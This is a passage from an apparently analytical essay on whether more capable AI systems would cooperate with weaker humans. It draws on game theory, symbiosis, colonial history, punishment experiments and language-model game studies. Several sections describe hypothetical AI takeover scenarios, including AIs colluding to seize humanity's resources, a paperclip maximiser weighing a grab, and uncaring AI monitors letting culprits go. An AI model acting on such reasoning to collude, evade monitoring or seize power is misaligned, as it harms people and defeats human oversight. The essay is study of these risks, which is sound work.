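A player who starts with 50 tokens gains 30 a round from this arrangement. One who starts with 75 gains only 5, and one who starts with 90 loses 10. By the formula in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019), equal players can sustain full cooperation with a discount factor of 0.25. If one player has 75 tokens, the discount factor must be at least 0.75. If one has more than 80, they can't sustain full cooperation however patient they are. Hauser and colleagues prove that extreme inequality rules out full cooperation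 in a wide class of such games.

They don't show that great inequality rules out cooperation altogether. If the poorer player put in all 10 of its tokens and the richer one put in 20 of its 90, they would end up with 24 and 94, both better off than on their own. So even this much inequality leaves room for a deal that favors the stronger side.

Hauser and colleagues tested their predictions online with 203 pairs of players, who played at least 20 rounds. Some players had 75 tokens a round and others 25, and in some pairs the experimenters multiplied one player's contributions by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3. Pairs did best when the richer player was also more productive. When the richer player was less productive, cooperation quickly broke down.

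A player with a multiplier of 1.9 gets back 0.95 of each token it contributes, so it loses almost nothing by cooperating. With a multiplier of 1.3, it gets back only 0.65. If both players contribute everything, the richer but less productive player ends up with 72.5 tokens, fewer than the 75 it started with.

*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) confirmed this pattern in experiments with more than 1,600 people. But when the group received a fixed reward for reaching a target, unequal resources lowered the total payoff regardless of who was more productive, probably because people disagreed about how much each should contribute.

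An advanced AI might well be both richer and more productive than people, which is the condition most favorable to cooperation in these games. But the rules of the games give the weaker player half of whatever the stronger one contributes. An AI that could invest its resources privately would keep the whole return.

### Partners in nature

Plants and animals also cooperate with partners much weaker than themselves. Soybeans, for example, house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, small swellings on their roots. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Converting nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could have used to multiply, and soybeans can't reliably keep out strains that convert little of it. If the plant fed every strain equally, these less productive strains would spread.

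To see what prevents this, experimenters replaced the air around some soybean nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so that the bacteria inside could supply the plant with almost no nitrogen. Within two days, those nodules were letting in less oxygen. The bacteria in them reproduced about half as much as bacteria that could supply nitrogen.

The standard the bacteria have to meet depends on which other strains the plant has. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) gave pea plants pairs of strains, including one that supplied nitrogen at about 30 per cent of the normal rate. The plants supported this mediocre strain when the other strain supplied none, but when the other was a normal strain, nodules with the mediocre one contained far fewer nitrogen-fixing cells. Workers who compete with AI could be in a similar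 position, since the same work might be good enough only until a better supplier is available.

Underwood and colleagues also looked at nodules that contained both a good strain and a useless one. The plants cut support to the whole nodule, so the good bacteria suffered along with the useless ones. A stronger partner that can't tell which of its partners is cheating may punish all of them.

Cooperating doesn't always protect the weaker partner. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) gave plenty of nitrogen fertilizer to a small relative of alfalfa whose root nodules housed normal, working bacteria. The plant could now get nitrogen from the fertilizer, and its nodules changed in much the same way as nodules housing bacteria that supplied none.

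Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, show how well usefulness can protect a weaker partner. Some of the larger fish are predators that could easily swallow the cleaners but rarely do. A cleaner can remove more than a thousand parasites a day, and new ones keep arriving, so a living cleaner is worth more to a predator than one small meal.

Cleaners can cheat too, by eating the client's protective mucus, which they prefer to its parasites. How they treat a client depends on how it can respond. They rarely cheat predators. Clients that roam widely can go to another cleaner if one bites them, and cleaners tend to serve them first. Clients that live near a single cleaner often have to wait, and their main defense is to chase it when it cheats.

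In all these cases, the stronger partner needs something from the weaker one and can tell, at least roughly, whether it is getting it. This doesn't take foresight, because natural selection favored plants and fish that responded in these ways. The examples are therefore evidence about which arrangements benefit both sides, but only weak evidence of what an agent would do if it could look for a better arrangement.

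People could also be the stronger partner, at least for now. Mohseni considers a population of AI systems in which the variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Systems that care about people then last only if systems that don't care reliably suffer losses, for example when developers retire them or customers leave. Like the soybeans, people can impose these losses only while they can detect such systems and have something to withhold from them.

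### When the stronger partner can do without

Mitochondria, the structures that produce most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. The partnership is one of the longest known, but it is far from equal. Mohseni notes that most of the mitochondria's genes moved to the host's nucleus, which gave the host control over them.

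Even this partnership can end. In *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (2016), Karnkowska and colleagues found no trace of mitochondria in *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla, although its ancestors had them. In the gut, where there is little oxygen, the microbe can get its energy without mitochondria. But mitochondria also help to build clusters of iron and sulfur that cells need to survive. They became dispensable after the microbe's ancestors acquired bacterial genes for building these clusters elsewhere in the cell.

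*Monocercomonoides* is a rare exception, and nearly all complex cells still have mitochondria or some remnant of them. This is only weak evidence that dependence usually lasts, because few cells have acquired a substitute for everything mitochondria do, whereas AI companies are deliberately trying to build substitutes for human labor.

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors, trucks and cars took over most of their work. Owners bred fewer and sent many to slaughter. At the peak, roughly a quarter of American cropland went to feeding working animals, so replacing them also freed land for other uses. Horses could still pull a plow as well as before, but their work was no longer worth what it took to feed them. Their numbers later recovered to several million, mostly because people enjoyed riding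 and keeping them.

Horses show what can happen to a party whose only leverage is its labor. Unlike horses, people can own the land that feeds them, vote, sue, strike or destroy the machines that replace them, though they could lose these other kinds of leverage.

People also tend to choose examples like this one because of how they ended. Counting every species is misleading too, though an optimist could point out that humans leave most species alone, and that people and jellyfish mostly avoid each other. Suppose a strong species wants nothing from 950 of its 1,000 neighbors and wipes out 40 of the other 50. It has left 96 per cent of its neighbors alive, but destroyed 80 per cent of those that had something it wanted. For an AI that wanted land and energy, people would be among the neighbors that have something it wants.

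### Trade, alliance and conquest

In the early seventeenth century, the Banda Islands, now part of Indonesia, were the world's only source of nutmeg. Dutch traders pressed local leaders to sign contracts to sell only to them. The islanders kept selling to English and Asian merchants, and in 1609 they killed a Dutch admiral and many of his men. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company conquered the islands. Perhaps 1,000 of the about 15,000 inhabitants remained after the killing, starvation, enslavement and flight. The company divided the nutmeg groves into plantations and brought in enslaved people to work them.

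The company wanted the nutmeg, and it could replace the people who grew it. Their ability to retaliate didn't save them either, because they could kill an admiral but not stop the fleet that came later.

The same company behaved differently in Japan, where the government was strong enough to expel it. From 1641 it accepted confinement to a tiny artificial island in Nagasaki harbor and traded there on Japanese terms for the rest of its existence. The company wanted profit in both places, so the contrast suggests that its behavior depended more on what it could get away with than on its attitude to trade, although the two societies differed in many other ways.

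A weaker people can also do fairly well out of an alliance. The Tlaxcalans of central Mexico fought Hernán Cortés in 1519 and then joined him against their Aztec enemies. Cortés had about a thousand Spaniards at the final siege of the Aztec capital in 1521 and depended on tens of thousands of indigenous allies. Afterwards, the Spanish crown handed many other towns over to individual conquerors but refused to do so with Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans kept their own local government and many privileges until Mexico became independent three centuries later.

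The Tlaxcalans' alliance with Spain didn't protect them from European diseases, taxes or the loss of some of their land. But Spain kept much of its side of the bargain long after it could have overpowered them. It also still found them useful. In 1591, for example, about 400 Tlaxcalan families moved north to help settle a violent frontier in return for further privileges. So the case is better evidence that a strong power will honor a deal with a useful ally than that it will honor one with an ally it no longer needs. The alliance also helped Spain conquer the Tlaxcalans' neighbors. An AI could similarly treat some people well because they helped it overpower others.

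We can't tell from these cases how often strong powers conquer their trading partners, because conquests attract more attention than centuries of uneventful trade, while some peoples who lost everything left few records of their own. The conquerors were also human, and some Spaniards argued on religious grounds for treating indigenous people better. An AI that didn't care about people would have no such internal pressure.

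### Whether trade prevents violence

Salib and Goldstein suggest that the value of trade may explain why countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to go to war. Researchers have studied this question in far more cases than a few famous conquests.

Some of the best evidence comes from comparisons within countries. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), Saumitra Jha compares South Asia's medieval overseas trading ports with other towns in the region. Muslim merchants in the ports gave Hindus access to Indian Ocean trade networks that Hindus could neither seize nor easily copy. Between 1850 and 1950, these ports were about five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots, even though Europeans had broken Muslim dominance of the trade about two centuries earlier.

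Tolerant towns might have attracted more trade. Jha tries to rule this out by using the location of medieval natural harbors, which made overseas trade possible for reasons largely unrelated to local tolerance. This makes a causal effect more plausible, but other differences between ports and inland towns could still explain the result. What the Muslim merchants offered was also hard to replace and couldn't be taken by force, an advantage people might not have in dealing with AI.

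The evidence on wars between countries is less clear. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), Oneal and Russett found that between 1885 and 1992, pairs of countries had fewer military disputes when trade with each other made up a larger share of their economies. But countries also trade less when they expect to fight. In *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny allowed for influence in both directions and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that trade does reduce conflict once the analysis properly accounts for countries' size and distance from each other.

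Even if trade makes war less likely, it can fail to prevent a very destructive one. Britain and Germany were among each other's largest trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

Whether a country has other trading partners may matter as much as how much it trades. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Martin, Mayer and Thoenig found that two countries were less likely to fight when they traded more with each other, but more likely when they traded more with the rest of the world. A country with many suppliers loses less by fighting one of them. By the same reasoning, trade with people would do less to restrain an AI that could get most of what it needed from other AIs.

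## Whether other powerful agents would punish mistreatment of the weak

If people could neither strike back at an AI nor withhold anything it needed, it would lose by mistreating them only if someone else punished it. In the communities described earlier, strangers punish cheats partly because they might be the next victims. Other powerful AIs might not have that fear when the victims are people, so they would need another reason to step in.

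### What people do for strangers

Third-party punishment means that someone other than the victim punishes a wrongdoer. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004), one student had 100 points and could transfer up to 50 to a second student, who had none. A third student had 50 points to spend on fines, and each point spent took 3 from the first student. They played once and anonymously, so a third party who cared only about money would never have spent anything. But about 60 per cent of third parties spent points on fines when the first student gave less than half. If the first student gave nothing, the fine averaged 42 points, which left that student with 58, slightly more than the 50 from an equal split.

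Third parties could also impose fines in a prisoner's dilemma, and 46 per cent of them fined a player who had defected against a cooperator. The defector gained 10 points by defecting and lost about 10 in fines, so defecting brought almost no advantage. When both players had defected, only 21 per cent of third parties fined them.

In a further experiment, victims punished more severely than outsiders did. For every 10 points that a student kept beyond an equal share, victims' fines took away about 14 points and outsiders' about 6, so selfishness was profitable only when the punisher was an outsider. Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that this may be because the design allowed only one outsider. Two outsiders who each imposed the same fine would have taken away about 12 points, enough to deter selfishness, but each might have left the punishing to the other.

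How willing people are to punish depends on where they live and whom they would be protecting. Joseph Henrich and colleagues, whose work Jarrett describes, tested 1,762 people in 15 societies and found some willingness to punish in all of them. But Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, found that villagers in Fiji were much less willing to punish than American students were, both as victims and as third parties. In experiments with indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea, third parties protected victims in their own group much more than other victims, whichever group the wrongdoer came from. AIs with a similar bias would protect other AIs more than they would protect people.

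In real life, wrongdoers can often hit back at a third party who punishes them, which they couldn't do in Fehr and Fischbacher's games. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports an experiment at two railway stations in Cologne. Actors threw either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of litter onto the platform near a passenger standing alone. About 15 per cent of passengers confronted them over the cup and 14 per cent over the bag, although people surveyed at the stations thought the bag was worse. Among those surveyed who said the littering would bother them but they wouldn't confront anyone, 54 per cent feared retaliation over the cup and 67 per cent over the bag.

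Passengers were more willing to punish by withholding help. When the actor dropped some books a few seconds after littering, only 12 or 13 per cent helped to pick them up, compared with 43 per cent in an earlier experiment without littering. Refusing to help is a safe way to punish, but it works only when the wrongdoer needs help.

Bystanders do more when someone is in danger. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* reviews studies of security-camera footage from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, in which at least one bystander intervened in just over 90 per cent of public conflicts and bystanders seldom became victims themselves. If fourteen bystanders each had only a 15 per cent chance of intervening, independently of the others, at least one would intervene about 90 per cent of the time.

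Bystanders have a harder time stopping a wrongdoer who has power over them. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* examines how people reacted in 2020 when a Minneapolis police officer knelt on George Floyd's neck. Bystanders pleaded with the officer and filmed him, but could not save Floyd. It took a more powerful institution, a court, to later convict the officer.

### Whether self-interest could replace anger

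Many people punish because unfairness makes them angry. An agent without such feelings might still punish to impress others, but this motive seems fairly weak even in people. In one study in *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, the share of American Democrats who punished rose from 19 to 23 per cent when others could see their choice, and the share of Republicans rose from 22 to 27 per cent. Both differences could be due to chance.

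AIs might also punish if they profited from it. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested this on people. One player had $20 and could keep it all or give half to another player. A third player could then take money from the first. Without a bonus, third parties punished 51 per cent of selfish choices and 8 per cent of fair ones. When they earned five cents per punishment, they punished 72 per cent of selfish choices, but also 23 per cent of fair ones. Players shared less once they knew the punisher was earning a bonus, even before anyone had punished them.

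At those rates, with a $10 fine, a selfish player could expect to end up with $12.80 and a fair one with $7.70 if punishers were paid, or $14.90 and $9.20 if they were unpaid. A player who cared only about money would keep it in both cases, so the players who shared must have had other reasons, and paying punishers seems to have weakened them. In another experiment, sharing recovered when the rules allowed punishers to fine only selfish players. AIs that profited from punishing each other would need a similar restriction and someone to enforce it.

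### Norms between generations of AIs

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett suggests that AIs might protect the weak because later AIs may surpass them. This relies on "intertemporal norms" that each generation of AIs would have to keep in turn.

Suppose each generation of AIs can rob all weaker agents, including people and the previous generation. A generation gives up 10 by sparing them, and would avoid losing 30 if its successor spared it. The norm is to spare anyone who has followed the norm and rob any AIs that have broken it. With a discount factor of 0.9, being spared later is worth 27 now, so a generation does better to give up 10 and follow the norm.

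An advantage of this arrangement over the human experiments is that the punisher profits by taking the wrongdoer's resources. But it would profit just as much by robbing an innocent generation, and only the next generation could punish it for that. The arrangement therefore works only if each generation knows whether earlier robberies were justified and expects its successor to know this too.

It must also expect to have a stronger successor. If the chance of having one is *s*, complying is worthwhile only if 27*s* is at least 10, so *s* must be at least about 37 per cent. People cannot avoid growing old, but an AI might upgrade itself, prevent anyone from building a successor, or give its successor the same goals as itself. A generation that was sure it would be the last would have no reason to comply. If earlier generations could foresee this, then by backward induction they would have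 no reason to comply either.

Even if the generations never ended, the norm might not cover people. Suppose each generation gives up 6 of the 10 by sparing older AIs and 4 by sparing people. Under a norm that protected only AIs, each generation would give up only 6 and get the same protection later. Both norms can be equilibria, but AIs do better under the narrower one because they can expect to become outdated AIs but not to become people.

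The broader norm could still prevail if AIs took cruelty to people as a sign that the culprit would also rob older AIs. But they would learn little from the cruelty if they already knew that every AI acted purely on calculation. Byrnes adds that a broad coalition of such agents might together abandon a norm for a rule that suited all its members better.

### The ten-AI gamble

AIs of the same generation might also keep each other in check. *Defect or Cooperate*, a 2018 forum post, describes ten hypothetical AIs of roughly equal power with different goals. One is a paperclip maximiser that controls a tenth of the available computers. It can share resources with the others or try to take everything, in which case the others will try to destroy it.

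Write *F* for the chance that its grab succeeds, and *G* for the chance that sharing holds because no other AI makes a successful grab. A failed grab leaves it with nothing. Sharing is then worth *G* × 1/10 of all resources and grabbing is worth *F* × all of them, so it prefers to share if

*G* ≥ 10*F*.

The post considers three cases, each with *G* equal to 1 − *F*. The table gives the values as percentages of all resources.

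| Chance that the others stop a grab | Value of sharing | Value of grabbing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% |

The AI therefore shares only if the others would stop it at least ten times in eleven. If they would stop it less often than that, all ten have a reason to grab first.

Distrust makes the AIs harder to deter. If each of the other nine would also make one attempt, *G* would fall to (1 − *F*)⁹, and grabbing would be worthwhile whenever *F* was above about 6 per cent, rather than 9 per cent. But the post assumes that whatever one AI uses is worthless to the rest, which it acknowledges is pessimistic. If their goals overlapped enough that sharing gave the paperclip maximiser the equivalent of 30 per cent of all resources, it would share unless *F* was above 23 per cent.

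Another assumption is that whoever grabs does so alone. Suppose instead that several AIs attack together and divide the winnings equally, and that sharing would otherwise be certain to hold. Attacking is then worthwhile for two AIs if their chance of success is above 20 per cent, and for six if it is above 60 per cent. Six AIs might well have that chance against four others of equal strength, so a group that could easily stop any single member might still break up.

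The post also predicts that the AIs will cooperate only until they can safely leave Earth and go their separate ways. A commenter points out that no person has ever controlled much of the world for long, but suspects that this is due more to people's short lives, fragility and limited ability to improve themselves than to fear of others uniting against them.

The calculation gives the AIs no reason to protect people, however well they deter each other. The other nine attack a grabber because it threatens their own resources, and an AI that robbed only people would pose no such threat. The post does describe a group of AIs, friendly to humanity, that discovers the paperclip maximiser's real goal. They might offer not to delete it if it let them add a restriction against harming people, and it might accept if it expected to lose a fight. But then people would be safe because the stronger AIs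 cared about them.

### Combining against people, or leaving them to others

Byrnes argues that if none of the AIs cared about people, they could all gain by agreeing to wipe out humanity and take what people owned. Suppose people own 5 per cent of all resources and each of ten AIs owns 9.5 per cent. If the AIs robbed people and split the proceeds equally, each would gain another 0.5 per cent of all resources. If they would lose everything by failing, they would need a chance of success above 95 per cent to make the attempt worthwhile. They might easily have that against people who couldn't fight back, and there would be no powerful AI outside the coalition to punish them.

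People could try to divide the coalition. If five AIs were enough to block the robbery, people could give each of them slightly more than 0.5 per cent of all resources and keep nearly half of what they had. But the AIs could make the same threat the following year, and after four such transfers people would have about 0.3 per cent.

People would be more likely to be protected if several AIs cared about them, but each AI might leave the work to the others. Mohseni describes care for people as a public good among AIs, because an AI that helps people also benefits every other AI that wants them to do well. Suppose protecting people takes 6 units of resources, and each of ten AIs values people's safety at 4 units. Together they value it at 40, but none would protect people alone, because it would spend 6 units on something it values at 4. They could agree to contribute 0.6 units each, especially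 if they could check each other's code, but AIs that don't care about people could also use this ability to organise a robbery.

In Mohseni's model, an AI gives resources to people only if every AI that cares more about them has already given all it has. If AIs also grow in proportion to what they keep, a single AI that has some resources and cares too little about people will eventually reduce their share to what they need for their pre-AI standard of living, or less. One well-aligned AI can't prevent this by itself.

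Monitoring could stop uncaring AIs from spreading. Suppose caring AIs leave 10 per cent of their resources for people and uncaring AIs leave nothing. The uncaring AIs spread unless monitors take at least 10 per cent of their resources on average. If monitors confiscate half the resources of each uncaring AI they catch, they must catch at least one in five.

The danger is greater if the monitors are AIs too, because uncaring monitors may let culprits go. Suppose a population made up entirely of caring AIs would catch 25 per cent of culprits. Uncaring AIs then die out if they make up less than a fifth of the population, and take over if they make up more. If the caring population would catch 60 per cent, the threshold rises to two thirds. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the AI population. A law meant to protect people after they had lost their leverage would have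 the same problem, since an AI would probably have to enforce it, and people's safety would depend on how much that AI cared about them.

### Stronger observers

An AI with nothing to fear from any agent it knows of might still worry about powerful agents it hasn't encountered. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that far more powerful beings probably exist somewhere, such as advanced alien civilisations, a god, or whoever is running our world if it is a simulation. If these beings share norms and treat others according to how well those others follow the norms, even a selfish superintelligence has a reason to comply.

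*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 forum post, points out that this assumes the civilisations exist, are broadly rational, coordinate with each other and care about what happens far away. Some might prefer to hide, or be indifferent. An AI also can't follow their norms without knowing what they are.

Suppose an AI would gain 10 by taking people's resources and would lose 1,000 if punished. It should hold back only if taking them makes punishment more than one percentage point more likely. Observers who protect the weak would make punishment more likely, but others might punish the AI for holding back if they wanted it to use those resources for something else. Bostrom concedes that people often don't know what such observers' norms require, and expects a superintelligence to be better at working it out. But it might discover that the norms favored cooperation among the powerful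 and did not cover people. Bostrom also suggests that it may be wrong to insist that human norms prevail no matter what.

*An appeal to AI superintelligence* offers a future AI reasons to preserve humanity. A commenter compares such reasons to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward or punishment outweighs everything else. The commenter also worries that an AI persuaded this way might keep people alive without giving them lives worth living.

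## Whether more capable players cooperate more in experiments

If foresight leads agents to cooperate, more capable players should cooperate more, at least when their partners can retaliate and the game is likely to continue. Experimenters have tested this on people and, more recently, on language models.

Experiments can test the prediction by checking whether more capable players are better at cooperating when cooperation increases their own payoff. A high rate of cooperation isn't enough to confirm the prediction, because a capable player that cares only about its own payoff should still defect in a single round and in a known last round, and should exploit a partner who never retaliates.

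### Students sorted by test score

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. The result held up under several statistical checks, but students at selective universities may differ from others in ways other than intelligence.

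*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) reports a more direct test at the University of Warwick. Students first took a reasoning test. The experimenters then invited high scorers and low scorers back to separate sessions, without explaining how they had chosen the groups. Within each session, students played many repeated games with changing, anonymous partners. After each round, the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing.

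Each player earned 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. Under grim trigger, steady cooperation is an equilibrium at any continuation probability above (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 8 per cent, so the students had good reason to cooperate. High and low scorers started out cooperating at about the same rate. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the low scorers about 40 per cent.

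The high scorers were not simply nicer, since both groups were about equally likely to say after the experiment that they had cooperated because it was right. When the experimenters lowered the chance of another round to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session of high scorers. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, but it was riskier. To prefer grim trigger to permanent defection, a player now had to believe there was at least a 38 per cent chance that their partner would also use grim trigger, up from 16 per cent.

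Proto and colleagues attribute most of the difference to mistakes in carrying out a strategy. Low scorers more often defected immediately after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 units and put 23 units at risk in every later round. They were no more forgiving than high scorers when a partner defected, so each slip tended to provoke retaliation. A small difference in how often players slip can greatly affect how long cooperation lasts. Two grim-trigger players who each slip in 1 per cent of rounds have an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds without a slip, compared with 36 per cent if each slips in 5 per cent of rounds.

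Other games support this explanation. In a repeated stag hunt, where nobody gains by abandoning a cooperating partner, high and low scorers did equally well. In another game, which offered a small immediate gain for breaking a good arrangement, the high scorers again did better.

Many of the low scorers also chose a poor strategy. In their last five games, about 44 per cent of them always defected, although tit-for-tat or grim trigger would have earned them 28 per cent more against the other people in their group. The high scorers played faster and so had more practice. But when Proto and colleagues compared people who had played the same number of rounds, 43 per cent of the low scorers always defected, against 21 per cent of the high scorers.

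This is good evidence for the optimistic view. Defecting was usually a mistake in this game, and more intelligent people made the mistake less often. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, had a less lasting effect. When the experimenters sorted other students by this trait, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the gap narrowed as both groups learned that cooperating earned them more.

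When high and low scorers played together, the high scorers earned more at first, but the two groups' payoffs converged by the end, so there was little sign that the high scorers were exploiting the others. The low scorers also did better in these mixed sessions than among themselves. But everyone had the same available moves and payoffs, so even the most intelligent player could not escape retaliation.

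The players also didn't know how intelligent their partners were. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues) found that revealing this reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. In a game where two players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent ones tried to force the outcome they preferred. An AI dealing with people would often know that it was more capable than they were.

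### Language models in a single round

Researchers studied cooperation between machines before language models could play these games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites work by Emilio Calvano and colleagues on programs that learned to set prices by trial and error. Without any instruction to collude, the programs cooperated with each other to keep prices high, at their customers' expense.

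Many recent experiments compare ordinary language models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had four pairs of these models play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, 100 times each. In the public goods game, four players choose whether to put their points into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally, so a player gets back only half of what it puts in. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated.

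| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma: ordinary | Reasoning | Public goods: ordinary | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning could also make a single model less cooperative. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason through fifteen steps before answering, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 per cent. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by about 58 per cent.

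These games lasted a single round, so nobody could retaliate. The results therefore don't count against the view that foresight leads to cooperation, but they do show that GPT-4o's high rate of cooperation was not due to foresight. An ordinary model that cooperates in nearly every game may not have worked out that it could earn more by defecting.

Reasoning had less consistent effects on third-party punishment. When one player treated another unfairly, GPT-4o paid to punish the wrongdoer in 98 per cent of trials, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59 per cent. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, punished in all 100 trials, compared with 95 for V3. Yet R1 never cooperated in either of the games in the table, so a model's willingness to punish unfairness may be a poor predictor of how it will treat its own partner.

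### Repeated games in groups

Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but the more o1 players a group contained, the less the group earned in total. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and ended below half.

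Groups of o1 cooperated about 20 per cent of the time in the repeated game, the same as in a single round, while groups of GPT-4o almost always cooperated in both. So neither model seems to have responded much to the prospect of later rounds. But the experimenters had deliberately not told the models that the game would repeat, only that "future interactions are uncertain", to keep them from drawing on what they had read about repeated games. o1's low cooperation therefore may not mean that it was too short-sighted to see that everyone would earn more by cooperating. Its behavior was also not fixed, since it contributed more when it played with GPT-4o.

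Retaliating is also harder in a public goods game than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who stops contributing in response to a free rider also hurts everyone else in the group. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, partly solved this problem by allowing fines. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens and chose between a group that allowed rewards and fines and one that didn't. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members. In the group with fines, a player could then give up one token to take three from someone else.

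If all seven joined the same group, a player who contributed nothing would save 20 tokens but lose its share of the return on them, for a net gain of about 15. If each of the other six spent one token on fining that player, it would lose 18 tokens, more than it gained by free riding.

Reasoning models still contributed less than most ordinary ones. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, compared with 9.2 for o1-preview and 5.4 for o1-mini. People in an earlier experiment of similar design averaged 18.3.

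But one reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when set to reason more, giving 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 and then 37.0 tokens a round. At the high setting, the players would have earned more, 40 tokens each, if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. They also used more fines relative to rewards at the higher settings, which probably explains some of the fall in earnings. Results at the high setting varied so much that the trend in contributions may not be reliable.

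The experimenters changed everyone's labels each round, so players could not build a reputation. Players could fine a free rider immediately, but could not avoid that player later. A self-interested player therefore had little reason to pay for fines and could leave them to others. These experiments show that reasoning models can fail to solve a group problem when they can't keep track of who did what. They are much weaker evidence of how the same models would treat a partner they expected to meet again.

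### Repeated games with one partner

In a prisoner's dilemma with one partner, a model can respond directly to how that partner has treated it. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the models were told the number of rounds. The table shows what different strategies would earn with the standard payoffs.

| Way of playing ten rounds | Against tit-for-tat | Against a partner who always cooperates | Against a partner who always defects |
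|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defect in the last round | 32 | 32 | 9 |

A player that always defects does very well against someone who never retaliates, but against tit-for-tat it earns less than half of what it could. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, almost always defected, cooperating in only 2.1 per cent of rounds after its partner cooperated and 1.0 per cent after its partner defected. Claude Opus 4.6 played close to tit-for-tat, with rates of 92.8 and 4.5 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, so a partner could gain by mistreating it.

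Newer models did not consistently cooperate more. In prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The models differed much less in games that tested coordination or strategic reasoning, so strategic skill doesn't seem to explain the differences in cooperation.

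Larger models cooperated more than smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. The larger Claude models cooperated around 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the smaller ones. But Affonso tested most of the larger models only against fixed strategies, with a single trial of each pairing, while most of the smaller ones also played each other. The gap may partly reflect this difference in partners, because a model that often faces GPT-5 Nano will cooperate less than one that often faces tit-for-tat, even if both are equally willing to cooperate.

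A fairer comparison is between versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 and 39.8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. So the large drop that Li and Shirado found in single rounds did not appear here. These models may have reasoned their way to cooperation about as often as to defection, or reasoning may have had little effect on them.

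The overall cooperation rate can also hide an improvement in how well a model chooses when to cooperate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three older models and three newer reasoning models play 20 rounds with scripted partners. Some partners used an extortionate strategy like those of Press and Dyson, and others used a generous one that rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. The experimenters also gave each partner a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none.

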